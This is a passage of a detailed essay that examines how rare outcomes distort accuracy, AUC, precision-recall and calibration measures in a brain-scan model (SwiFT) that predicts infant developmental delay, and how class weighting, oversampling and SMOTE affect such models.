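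The sample of babies also limits how widely the results apply. França and colleagues decline to extend their findings to very preterm babies or those with significant white matter damage, because the preterm infants in their sample from the cohort were mostly healthy and mostly born only moderately early. The same caution applies to SwiFT. Styll and colleagues have not published a follow-up that tests the model further. They last revised their paper in January 2025, and no journal version seems to have appeared since.

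## How rare delay distorts accuracy and other measures

Styll and colleagues compared SwiFT with several models, including XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many small decision trees. For cognitive delay, XGBoost classified 93.8% of the test infants correctly. Its balanced accuracy was 50.0% with no spread across the folds, which almost certainly means that it predicted no delay for every infant. If so, 6.2% of the test infants were delayed, and a model could reach the same 93.8% accuracy without any brain scans by always predicting no delay.

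When 5% of children are delayed, flagging nobody gives an accuracy of 95%. A model can beat that only if its correct detections outnumber its false alarms, because each detection adds a correct classification and each false alarm removes one. Suppose a model found 20 of the 31 children with cognitive delay in the Connectome cohort and wrongly flagged 30 of the other 588. Most doctors would find it useful, but its accuracy would be 93.4%, lower than the 95% from flagging nobody.

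One of the significant improvements that Styll and colleagues report is in accuracy for language delay, where SwiFT reached 83.9% and XGBoost 79.5% (p = 0.004). Because 18% of children were delayed, a model that flagged nobody would be 82% accurate, about two percentage points below SwiFT.

### Working back to sensitivity

Styll and colleagues don't report sensitivity, specificity or the threshold they used. The first two can be recovered from the figures they do report. Write p for prevalence, A for accuracy, B for balanced accuracy, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. By definition,

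A = p × Se + (1 − p) × Sp

B = (Se + Sp) / 2

These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

Se = [2B(1 − p) − A] / (1 − 2p)

Sp = 2B − Se

The best cognitive result came from a pretrained network that predicted all three outcomes at once, with an accuracy of 95.6% and a balanced accuracy of 66.0%. At a prevalence of 5%, its sensitivity is (1.32 × 0.95 − 0.956) / 0.90, or about 33%, and its specificity is about 98.9%. The network therefore missed about two-thirds of the delayed children.

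The table shows the same calculation for the SwiFT version with the highest balanced accuracy on each outcome. It gives results for both the prevalence in the whole cohort and the approximate prevalence in the test folds if 100 typical infants always stay in the training set.

| Outcome | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Assumed prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
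| Cognitive | 95.6% | 66.0% | 5% | 33% | 98.9% | 61% |
| Cognitive | 95.6% | 66.0% | 6% | 32% | 99.6% | 85% |
| Language | 81.3% | 62.7% | 18% | 34% | 91.8% | 47% |
| Language | 81.3% | 62.7% | 21% | 31% | 94.8% | 61% |
| Motor | 94.5% | 58.4% | 5% | 18% | 98.5% | 39% |
| Motor | 94.5% | 58.4% | 6% | 17% | 99.4% | 66% |

The estimated sensitivity barely changes with the assumed prevalence, so even the best versions probably missed about two thirds of the children with cognitive or language delay and about four fifths of those with motor delay. The positive predictive value is far less certain. An accuracy of 95.6% means about 27 errors among 619 infants. If 31 children are delayed and the network misses 21, about 6 of the errors are false alarms. If 37 are delayed and it misses 25, only about 2 are. Raising the assumed prevalence by one percentage point therefore cuts the estimated number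 of false alarms by two thirds.

All of this is approximate because the published figures are averages over folds. Averaging has little effect on sensitivity and specificity as long as every fold has the same share of delayed children, and Styll and colleagues balanced the folds by Bayley-III score. It affects the positive predictive value more, because that value is a ratio and the average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

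For cognition, the same network without pretraining had a published accuracy of 96.4% and a balanced accuracy of 59.7%. At a prevalence of 5%, these figures imply an impossible specificity of 100.5%. They are consistent only if at most 4.5% of the test infants were delayed, whereas XGBoost's result implies 6.2%. Rounding and slightly uneven folds are unlikely to explain this gap. Perhaps the test infants differed between experiments, or the two measures came from different runs or thresholds. Either way, the sensitivity for cognitive delay cannot be estimated more precisely than "about a third".

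The four older baseline models did much worse. By the same calculation, none detected more than about 7% of the children with cognitive delay. Part of the difference may come from where each model's threshold fell. Styll and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of only 51.2% but an AUC of 59.8% (0.598 on the usual 0-to-1 scale) for the Brain Network Transformer, a baseline that works from a table of correlations. It ranked infants somewhat better than chance, but few delayed children had a predicted risk above the threshold. SwiFT's best result for cognitive delay is 15 points higher in balanced accuracy but only 3 points higher in AUC.

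### What a flag means for one child

The positive predictive value follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence:

PPV = (Se × p) / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

The numerator is the share of all infants who are delayed and flagged. The second term in the denominator is the share who are flagged but not delayed. If 5% of infants are delayed, the cognitive result gives 1.66 true detections and 1.06 false alarms per 100 infants, so the PPV is 1.66 / 2.72, or 61%.

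When delay is rare, most of a model's flags can be false alarms even if its specificity seems high. At 5% prevalence, there are 19 non-delayed children for each delayed one, so for at least half the flags to be right, the false positive rate (one minus specificity) must be no more than one nineteenth of the sensitivity. A model with 60% sensitivity would need a specificity of almost 97%. If its specificity were 90%, about three out of four flags would be wrong.

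The same network would have different predictive values in hospitals with different rates of delay. If a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 98.9% held everywhere, the positive predictive value (PPV) would be 38% where 2% of children are delayed and 87% among very preterm infants like those in London, 19% of whom had cognitive delay. Sensitivity and specificity would probably change too, because very preterm infants have different brains and different reasons for delay. A neonatal unit therefore could not quote parents a PPV from the mostly healthy Connectome cohort.

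With sensitivity and specificity fixed, an increase in prevalence from 5% to 6% raises the PPV only from 61% to 66%. The PPV jumps to 85% in the table because the specificity there also varies. It was inferred from rounded averages, and a difference of less than one percentage point is enough to remove most of the false alarms.

Parents would learn rather little from a negative result. About 3.4% of the infants the network did not flag would still be delayed, compared with 5% of all infants.

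### A balanced accuracy higher than the AUC

The best cognitive result is also odd because its balanced accuracy (66.0%) is higher than its AUC (62.7%). This can happen, but it isn't what a well-behaved model produces.

The AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, researchers lower the threshold step by step and plot sensitivity against the false positive rate. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the model flags nobody, and ends in the top right, where it flags everybody. Each threshold is one point on the curve. If straight lines join a single point to the two corners, the area under them is

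(1 + Se − false positive rate) / 2

which is the balanced accuracy at that threshold. Some researchers even report this quantity as the AUC, as in *Immune Centroids Oversampling Method for Binary Classification*.

If the full ROC curve is concave, meaning that it bulges upwards everywhere, it cannot run below those two lines, so the AUC must be at least as high as the balanced accuracy at any threshold. A balanced accuracy above the AUC therefore means the curve sags somewhere in at least one fold. In the sagging stretch, a higher predicted risk does not go with a higher chance of delay. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) reports that some medical statisticians consider it irrational and even unethical to base medical decisions directly on such scores. But it also notes that curves drawn from real data are usually not concave. With five or six delayed children, the curve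 rises in five or six large steps.

If the averages are taken at face value, the flagged third of the delayed children rank above nearly everyone else and contribute about 0.33 to the AUC. For the total to be 0.627, the other two thirds must rank above non-delayed, unflagged children only about 45% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The network may therefore have recognised a minority of delayed children while having no useful information about the rest. That would be interesting, since delay has many causes and some may show on a scan much more clearly than others. It would also be unusual, because if the predicted risks in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a model with this AUC would detect only about 3% of delayed children at a specificity of 98.9%.

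Another possible explanation is that the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the test results. If a model with no predictive ability is tested on five delayed infants and many others without delay, and researchers pick the threshold that gives the highest balanced accuracy on those same infants, that balanced accuracy will average about 63%, while the AUC will still average 50%. Styll and colleagues don't say how they set the threshold, so this is only a possibility.

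Across all 24 SwiFT classification results, balanced accuracy and AUC never differ by more than 3.3 points, and the AUC is usually slightly higher. This would happen if nearly all the network's predicted risks were close to 0 or 1, with little difference between infants within each group. A plot of the predicted risks would show whether they were.

*Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) describes an algorithm that repairs a sagging curve by merging neighbouring risk levels that are in the wrong order, which yields the best achievable curve. With so few delayed children, though, the repair would mostly fit noise unless researchers then tested it on other infants.

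### Five delayed children in a test set

Styll and colleagues describe both a 70:15:15 split into training, validation and test sets and five-fold cross-validation. A 15% test set from 619 infants holds about 93, of whom about five have cognitive delay. XGBoost's results fit test sets of this size well. If it labelled every child as not delayed, four test sets with six delayed children and one with five would produce its reported 93.8% accuracy and 0.4-point spread. Even a full fifth of the cohort, as used in five-fold cross-validation, would contain only about six delayed children at 5% prevalence.

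When a test set has five delayed children, correctly identifying one more of them raises sensitivity by 20 percentage points and balanced accuracy by 10. Pretraining raised SwiFT's balanced accuracy for cognition from 59.7% to 66.0%, which is equivalent to less than one more delayed child identified per test set. Styll and colleagues found no significant change from pretraining and made a different version their main model. The 66.0% is also the highest of eight cognitive results, so chance probably inflated it.

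Sensitivity estimated from only five delayed children is very imprecise. If a model detects two of the five, its observed sensitivity is 40%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to about 85%. The result is therefore compatible with a model that misses nearly every delayed child and with one that finds most of them. The lower limit is the true sensitivity at which a model would detect two or more of the five only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the true sensitivity at which it would detect two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The probability of detecting k of n children is C(n, k) × Seᵏ × (1 − Se)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where Se is the true sensitivity and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k children from n. Adding the terms for two to five children and solving for the Se that makes the total 2.5% gives the lower limit, and doing the same with the terms for zero to two children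 gives the upper limit.

Pooling the folds narrows the confidence interval for sensitivity. If the five test sets together covered all 31 children with cognitive delay and the network detected 10, the interval would run from about 17% to 51%. That would rule out both a sensitivity near zero and a very good one, if we ignore the selection of the best result and the doubts about the threshold. The PPV remains very uncertain. In a single test set it might be calculated from only three flagged infants, and if two of them were truly delayed, the exact interval would run from 9% to 99%.

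The published spread does not reflect any of this. The best cognitive result is given as 66.0% ± 2.9, and a reader could easily take the 2.9 as a margin of error. But with five delayed children in a test set and a true sensitivity of 33%, chance alone gives the observed sensitivity a standard deviation of √(0.33 × 0.67 / 5), or 21 percentage points. Balanced accuracy should therefore vary by about 10 points from fold to fold. For the spread to be only 2.9, the model would have to detect the same number of delayed children in almost every test set. This could happen once by luck, but the spreads for all of SwiFT's cognitive and motor results lie between 1.2 and 4.0 points. They may come from repeated training runs on the same infants, or from heavily overlapping test sets. If so, they would measure how stable the training is, not how much the result might change with new babies.

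Even a correctly calculated spread over five folds would understate the uncertainty, because the training sets overlap. A standard deviation computed from five numbers is also very imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be nearly three times as large. In the most extreme case, XGBoost's balanced accuracy had no spread because the model missed all 31 delayed children across the five folds, but its true sensitivity could still be as high as 11%.

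### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Accuracy is misleading when delay is rare, and many machine learning researchers think the AUC is suspect too. They recommend the precision-recall curve instead. This curve plots precision (positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity) at every threshold, and the area under it (AUPRC) summarises the result. Average precision, a common estimate of this area, is the average of the precision values reached each time another delayed child is flagged.

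Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued for precision-recall curves in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positive cases, first with 1,000 negative cases and then with 10,000. At a threshold that detected half the positives, one classifier had a false positive rate of 16%. It raised 160 false alarms in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data, so its precision fell from about 75% to 25%. The ROC curve and its AUC did not change. Saito and Rehmsmeier concluded that readers of a ROC plot can easily overestimate how reliable a classifier's alarms will be.

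They also compared two classifiers with the same AUC of 0.8, only one of which placed many positives near the top of its ranking. The precision-recall curve showed this difference clearly. In real data, the choice of measure could even change which program scored best. On a set with 111 true genes for small regulatory RNAs and 13,444 false candidates, the program with the highest AUC (0.886) had an AUPRC of 0.054, while another with an AUC of 0.772 had an AUPRC of 0.106.

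Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) replied in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of three class ratios and found that each classifier's AUC and the ranking of the classifiers stayed the same, while the AUPRC changed drastically. They argue that the AUC is independent of imbalance rather than inflated by it, which is useful when the aim is to measure the classifier and not the dataset. The ROC curve also doesn't hide false alarms, since anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate the PPV at each point.

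For newborn studies, the strongest practical objection to the AUPRC is that its baseline changes with prevalence. A model that guesses at random has an expected AUPRC about equal to the prevalence, which is roughly 0.05 for cognitive delay and 0.18 for language delay in the Connectome cohort. An AUPRC of 0.25 would be impressive for cognitive delay but mediocre for language delay. Richardson and colleagues showed that subtracting the baseline or dividing by it doesn't fix this, because the effect of prevalence also depends on the shape of the curve. Reviewers therefore can't use the AUPRC to compare a study of mostly healthy babies with one of very preterm infants.

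McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly how the two areas differ in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* ("AUROC" is the ordinary AUC). In the terms used here, their result is

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [FPR(t) / flagged(t)]

Both averages are taken over the delayed children, with each child's predicted risk used in turn as the threshold t. FPR(t) is the false positive rate at that threshold, and flagged(t) is the share of all infants above it. The only difference that depends on the model is the division by flagged(t), which multiplies the false positive rate by 100 near the top of the ranking, where the model has flagged perhaps 1% of infants, and by 2 halfway down.

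Suppose a test set has 100 infants, five of them delayed, and the highest-ranked delayed child is in second place, just below a child without delay. Swapping the two raises average precision by 0.10. If the lowest-ranked delayed child is in 60th place, moving that child up to 59th raises average precision by only 0.0003. Either swap raises the AUC by about 0.002. In a test set this small, average precision can therefore depend heavily on the order of two or three infants at the top.

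The choice between the measures thus depends on which errors matter, whatever the prevalence. McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC when missed cases do serious harm, because those cases lie low in the ranking, and when researchers compare models with no particular use in mind. They recommend the AUPRC when false alarms do serious harm and fairness between groups is not a concern. By this reasoning, the AUC suits a tool for deciding which infants need closer follow-up. The AUPRC would suit a tool for filling a few places in an expensive programme, except that such a programme would probably have to treat different groups of infants fairly.

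Selecting models by AUPRC creates a fairness problem because it rewards improvements mainly in groups where the outcome is common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly selected models by either AUC or AUPRC. Selection by AUC improved both groups about equally, whereas selection by AUPRC favoured the group with the higher prevalence and, in the more realistic version of the simulation, reduced the other group's AUC. On four public datasets, the effect was mixed when the groups had similar prevalences and became clearer as the prevalences diverged. Selecting a network by AUPRC on a mixture of very preterm and term-born infants could likewise improve predictions for the preterm infants at the expense of the term-born ones, who are the majority and may include many of the delayed children.

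McDermott and colleagues also traced how the advice to prefer the AUPRC had spread. They searched more than 1.5 million papers, partly automating the search with a language model, and found 424 that called the AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

Researchers still disagree about using the AUC when classes are severely imbalanced. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls it potentially deceptive in such cases. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, uses average precision to choose between models but also reports the AUC. For predicting delay, critics of the AUC are right that it does not show how many alarms will be false, but the PPV at a stated threshold shows this more directly than the AUPRC does. SwiFT's accuracy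 made the network look better than it was, but its AUC, 0.627 for the best cognitive result, hardly did.

### What current guidance recommends

The most thorough recent guidance comes from Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, whose 2024 preprint, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assesses 32 measures. The final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025 and applies two criteria to each measure. The measure should be "proper", meaning that no model can score better on average than one that gives the correct probabilities. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or account explicitly for the harm from each type of error. Seventeen of the 32 measures meet both criteria.

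Accuracy and balanced accuracy are improper measures at most thresholds a doctor would choose, because each gives the two kinds of error a fixed weighting. Accuracy counts a missed delayed child and a false alarm as equally bad. At a prevalence of 5%, balanced accuracy counts the missed child as 19 times as bad, because there are 19 times as many children without delay. Neither weighting is based on how the errors would affect a family.

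Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that estimates the risk of cancer in women with an ovarian tumour. In 894 women, the model's estimates were too low overall. Correcting them improved all the strictly proper measures but worsened nearly all the improper summary measures of classification, including accuracy, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have kept the uncorrected model.

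Van Calster and colleagues' essential set is the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks in each outcome group, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. Researchers may add sensitivity and specificity, or the predictive values, as description. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the AUPRC because it ignores children the model correctly does not flag. They also advise against the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number and is the only measure that fails both demands. Richardson and colleagues suggest the partial AUC, which covers only part of the curve, for studying the top of a ranking, but Van Calster and colleagues reject it.

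This conflicts with advice from the infant imaging field. Hu and colleagues' review recommends supplementing accuracy and the AUC with the AUPRC, balanced accuracy or macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two outcome groups). Balanced accuracy did show that XGBoost's 93.8% accuracy was uninformative, so it is useful as a warning sign. But there is a stronger case for using Van Calster and colleagues' set of measures to judge whether a model could help anyone, because it includes the size of the predicted risks and the consequences of acting on them.

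Net benefit puts those consequences into a formula:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true detections and false alarms among n infants, and t is the risk at which treatment or follow-up becomes worthwhile. If doctors would act on a risk of 10%, they accept nine false alarms for each detection, so each false alarm cancels one ninth of a detection. With the estimated figures for cognitive delay at 5% prevalence, SwiFT would have a net benefit of 1.66 − 1.06/9, or about 1.5 detections per 100 infants after allowing for false alarms. Following up no infants has a net benefit of zero, and following up all of them would have a net benefit of −5.6.

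The order reverses when the intervention is cheap and harmless. If a hospital would accept more than about 28 unnecessary follow-up visits to find one delayed child, following every infant has a higher net benefit than following only those SwiFT flagged. A lower threshold might make the network more useful for this purpose, but Styll and colleagues' published figures don't show how many more delayed children it would find or how many more false alarms it would produce.

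## What weighted losses and oversampling change

Styll and colleagues trained SwiFT with a loss that gave extra weight to delayed and hard-to-classify children, and they suggest oversampling or synthetic data next. All three methods make the few delayed children count for more during training. A better ranking of infants would mean the model had learned something new about them, but in most experiments the added weight mainly raises the share of infants flagged, which researchers can also do by lowering the threshold, and it makes the predicted risks too high.

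### How each remedy works

A network learns by reducing a loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. The usual loss for one child is −ln(pₜ), where pₜ is the probability the network gave to the outcome that occurred. If a delayed child had a predicted risk of 10%, the loss is −ln(0.10) = 2.30. If a child without delay had a predicted risk of 5%, pₜ is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. But the Connectome cohort has 19 children without cognitive delay for each child with it, so the small losses from children without delay add up.

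Class weights multiply each child's loss by a number that depends on the child's outcome. With about 31 delayed children and 588 others, a weight of 19 for each delayed child and 1 for each other child gives the two groups roughly equal total weight in the loss.

Focal loss also reduces the influence of children whom the network already classifies well. Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues devised it for finding objects in photographs, where most of the image is easy background. The formula is

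FL = −α × (1 − pₜ)ᵞ × ln(pₜ)

where α is the class weight and γ controls how strongly the loss discounts easy cases. With α = 1 and γ = 2, the easy child above has a loss of 0.05² × 0.051 = 0.00013, and the hard one has a loss of 0.90² × 2.30 = 1.87. Under the ordinary loss, the hard child counted 45 times as much as the easy one. Now the ratio is about 14,500.

Focal loss also pulls predicted risks towards 50%, though in principle it keeps their order. If 5% of a group of similar infants become delayed, the ordinary loss is lowest when the network predicts a 5% risk, while focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest when it predicts about 25%.

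Random oversampling copies the delayed children's data until the groups are equal in size, which has nearly the same effect as a weight of 19. Random undersampling instead discards data from children without delay, which would leave 62 of the 619 infants in this cohort.

The synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE) creates new cases by blending real ones:

new case = A + λ × (B − A)

Here A is one delayed child's data, B is the data from one of the five most similar delayed children, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Blending raw fMRI scans this way is risky because two sleeping babies' brain signals don't rise and fall at the same moments, so a halfway blend cancels part of both. If the signals are unrelated and equally strong, a halfway blend fluctuates about 29% less than a real scan. All the blended scans are labeled "delayed", so a network could learn that weak fluctuations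 mean delay.

SMOTE makes more sense on tables of correlations between brain regions, but the 87 regions in Styll and colleagues' baseline models give 3,741 correlations per baby. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues' (2026) review, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, cites evidence that the method doesn't correct most classifiers' bias towards the common outcome when there are very many variables.

A generative network could instead learn to produce new scans of delayed children. It might learn normal variation in anatomy from the other 588 infants, but it would have to learn what delay looks like from the same 31 children. Even for tabular data, Intharah and colleagues found little independent evidence that such generators help. In one comparison of ten rebalancing methods, some of them generative, on 13 datasets, training without rebalancing was competitive on most datasets.

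Moving the decision threshold does not change the trained model. Researchers flag infants whose predicted risk is above, say, 5% instead of 50%, and choose the threshold using validation data or based on how harmful each type of error is.

| Remedy | Ranking of infants | Share flagged at a 50% threshold | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights | Usually little change | Rises | Too high |
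| Focal loss without class weights | Little change in principle | Little change in principle | Too close to 50% |
| Random oversampling | Usually little change | Rises | Too high |
| Random undersampling | Often worse in small cohorts | Rises | Too high |
| SMOTE | Usually little change | Rises | Too high, and often too extreme |
| Lower threshold | No change | No change at 50%, but more infants exceed the new threshold | No change |

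### Turning 50% back into 5%

Suppose researchers train a model on data rebalanced so that half the babies have cognitive delay, and it predicts a 50% risk for a new baby. That is the average risk in the training data, so the baby's scan has not raised or lowered the prediction. If 5% of babies in the real population develop a delay, this baby's risk should be about 5%.

The correction works on odds, the probability of delay divided by the probability of no delay:

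corrected odds = model's odds × [true prevalence / (1 − true prevalence)] ÷ [training prevalence / (1 − training prevalence)]

The model's odds and the training odds are both 0.50 / 0.50 = 1. The true odds of delay are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. The corrected odds are therefore 1 × 0.053 / 1 = 0.053, and the risk is 0.053 / 1.053, or 5%. By the same formula, a predicted risk of 80% becomes 17%, and a predicted risk of 95% becomes 50%.

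*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a correction of this kind. In simulations and in data from a large stroke trial, models trained on artificially balanced data were very poorly calibrated, and the corrected models generally did better. The correction needs the prevalence of delay among the babies who will get the prediction. In a unit whose babies resemble the very preterm London cohort, where 19% had cognitive delay, the 50% would become 19%, provided that the scans within each group, delayed and non-delayed, resemble those in the training data.

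Class weights require the same correction, because a weight of 19 multiplies the predicted odds by 19. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes an extreme example in which a suicide model used weights of 124/125 for people who died and 1/125 for everyone else. If that model was otherwise well calibrated, a predicted risk of 50% meant a true risk of 0.8%.

### What simulations and clinical data show

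van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested the remedies on logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted predictors. They simulated 24 scenarios, with 2,500 or 5,000 training patients, 3 to 24 predictors, and an outcome in 1%, 10% or 30% of patients. For each scenario they drew 2,000 training sets and tested the models on 100,000 new patients. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE never gave a higher median AUC than training on the original data.

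The corrections made the predicted risks much too high. When 10% of patients had the outcome, the typical predicted odds were at least eight times too high, close to the factor of nine that the formula above implies. At 1%, they were at least 90 times too high. Adjusting the average risk afterwards removed nearly all of this error, except in one scenario where undersampling left about 50 patients for a standard model with 24 predictors. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also found that SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, random oversampling made predictions too extreme, which the adjustment doesn't fix.

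They also trained models to detect cancer in 3,369 women with an ovarian tumour, 20% of whom had cancer. Without correction for class imbalance, logistic regression had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96% at a threshold of 50%. Rebalancing the training data, or lowering the threshold to 19% instead, gave sensitivities of 69–75% and specificities of 74–78%. The AUC was 0.79–0.80 in every case.

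In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the work to more flexible models. They ran 18 scenarios with 8 or 16 predictors and an outcome that affected 2%, 20% or 50% of patients. The table gives median AUCs for a scenario in which 2% of patients had the outcome. The training data for that scenario included about 36 affected patients, close to the 31 with cognitive delay in the Connectome cohort. A support vector machine places a boundary between patients with and without the outcome, and a random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

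| Model | No correction | Undersampling | Random oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

So rebalancing can improve ranking, and the gain was large for the support vector machine. But no corrected model beat plain logistic regression without correction. The simulated data had a simple structure that suits logistic regression, so this result might not hold for brain scans. On average, none of the corrections improved calibration, and recalibration often couldn't fully restore it.

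Other groups have since tested the claim on real patients, which helps because van Smeden and Van Calster worked on both simulation studies. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained a range of models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. The median change in AUC was −0.002 with random oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. All three worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome (0 or 1), by a median of 0.029 to 0.080. The one clear gain in ranking was in predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but made the Brier score seven times worse.

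Studies disagree somewhat about how much SMOTE harms calibration. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested random forests and gradient boosting, both based on decision trees, on five public datasets. SMOTE increased the average gap between predicted and observed risk by only 0.009, and its gains in ranking typically outweighed that. Undersampling was far worse, raising the gap from 0.008 to 0.395 on the most imbalanced dataset. Carriero and colleagues' results partly agree, because SMOTE harmed their random forest much less than their logistic regression. When 2% of cases had the outcome, SMOTE raised the Brier score of the logistic regression from 0.02 to 0.15 but that of the random forest only to 0.03. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* also found that recalibration on real data repaired most of the damage. It found that the prevalence formula didn't work for SMOTE, because blending changes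 what the affected cases look like as well as their number.

Much of SMOTE's good reputation comes from the choice of measure. Intharah and colleagues compared it with no resampling in 636 combinations of datasets and models. SMOTE scored higher in 83.5% of the comparisons on the G-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity, but in only 49.7% on AUC. With the two strongest types of model, a tuned threshold without resampling scored higher than SMOTE even on the G-mean.

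### Can weighting help a deep network learn at all?

Defenders of weighting can reply that these experiments mostly leave out a problem that deep networks have. A deep network learns from small batches of infants, and if 5% of infants are delayed, 44% of batches of 16 will contain no delayed child. The network can quickly reduce its loss by predicting a low risk for every infant, and may then improve little before it starts to memorise individual infants. Weights or balanced batches would give delayed children more influence early in training, when the network is forming its features.

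This is plausible, and the simulations can't refute it because they used at most 24 predictors and no deep networks. Andersen and colleagues included one neural network, whose AUC fell from 0.83 to between 0.80 and 0.82 after rebalancing. But its training data came from a survey that included about 35,000 people with diabetes, so it had plenty of positive cases. Andersen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to extremely small, highly imbalanced datasets.

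The closest evidence on deep networks comes from research on recognising rare types of object in photographs. Intharah and colleagues report that researchers in that field got better results when they trained on the natural mix of categories and rebalanced only late in training, or only for the final classifying layer, than when they rebalanced from the start. This suggests that networks learn features at least as well without rebalancing. Intharah and colleagues also tried SMOTE with a large pretrained network for tabular data, and it lowered the AUC by a median of 0.017.

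Styll and colleagues write that the weighted focal loss "significantly improved performance", but they give no results without it. SwiFT's results also make it doubtful that the loss had its usual effect. With full weighting and a 50% threshold, a model with SwiFT's best cognitive AUC would have a sensitivity and specificity of about 59% each, assuming predicted risks in both groups followed bell curves of equal width. The published figures imply a sensitivity of roughly 33% and a specificity of roughly 99%. Perhaps the class weights were mild or the threshold was not 50%. The network may also have memorised its training infants, so their losses were close to zero and multiplying them by 19 changed little.

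A fair test would be to train the same network with and without a weighted loss, using the same folds and several random starts, and compare the AUCs. If weighting raised the AUC, researchers could keep it and recalibrate the predicted risks on a sample with the natural proportion of delayed infants.

### Copies of test infants in the training set

Oversampling can leak test data into training, a risk that class weights don't carry. Suppose researchers copy each delayed infant's scan until there are 19 of each, then divide the data into five folds. When one copy lands in a test fold, each of the other 18 has a four in five chance of being in the training folds, so the network has almost certainly trained on that scan with the correct label. It can then score well by memorising scans. SMOTE applied before the split leaks less directly, by placing synthetic training cases on the lines between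 test infants and their neighbours.

Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, showed how much applying SMOTE before the train-test split can inflate the AUC. They generated 10,000 cases with five random features and labelled a random 10% as positive, so the features could not predict the labels. A classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split, but 0.48 when they applied it only to the training data.

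Vandewiele and colleagues then reproduced the methods of 11 published studies that predicted preterm birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. The studies all used one database of 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended in preterm birth. Those that reported an AUC gave values from 0.89 to 0.99. Vandewiele and colleagues could approach the published results only by oversampling before they split the data. When they oversampled correctly, after the split, the same methods had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.62.

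Correct oversampling raised the AUC in all 11 reproductions, by 2 to 11 percentage points over no oversampling. This is the best evidence for oversampling from a dataset where positive cases are about as scarce as in the Connectome cohort. But all 11 reproductions used data from the same women, most of the AUCs without oversampling were around 0.5 or lower, and with 38 positive cases, chance alone can easily shift an AUC by 5 points.

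The mistake also occurs in medical imaging. Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, measured its effect on 15 datasets of measurements taken from scans, mostly of tumours. Oversampling before the split inflated the AUC by up to 0.34, and the bias was larger in more imbalanced data. It also made the Brier score look better, so a good calibration result does not rule out the mistake. Demircioğlu judged that 5 of 34 relevant papers from 2023 had probably made this mistake. Intharah and colleagues estimated the share at 37% in a broader sample of SMOTE applications.

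Many of those applications also tested their models on resampled data, which inflates the positive predictive value. A model with 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a positive predictive value of 75% in a balanced test set but only 14% when 5% of children are delayed.

Styll and colleagues' weighted loss makes no copies, so it can't leak in this way. They also guarded against a related leak. They computed the group ICA patterns from the 100 typically developing infants, and they say they always kept those infants in the training set so that the patterns wouldn't contain information from test infants.

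### Better uses of the same infants, and more of them

Oversampling would add little to the methods Styll and colleagues already use. Randomly copying scans of delayed infants would have nearly the same effect as their class weights, and SMOTE is a poor fit for fMRI. They already make small changes to the position, shape and brightness of training scans, which is a simple way to create new examples from real infants' scans. Generated scans might add realistic variety, but a study would have to show that they improve the AUC on real infants and that the generator was not trained on the test infants' scans.

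A lower threshold would let SwiFT find more delayed children, but it would also flag many more children without a delay, because changing the threshold doesn't improve how well the model ranks delayed children above the others. With the best cognitive AUC and the bell curves assumed above, a sensitivity of 80% would mean flagging about two thirds of all babies.

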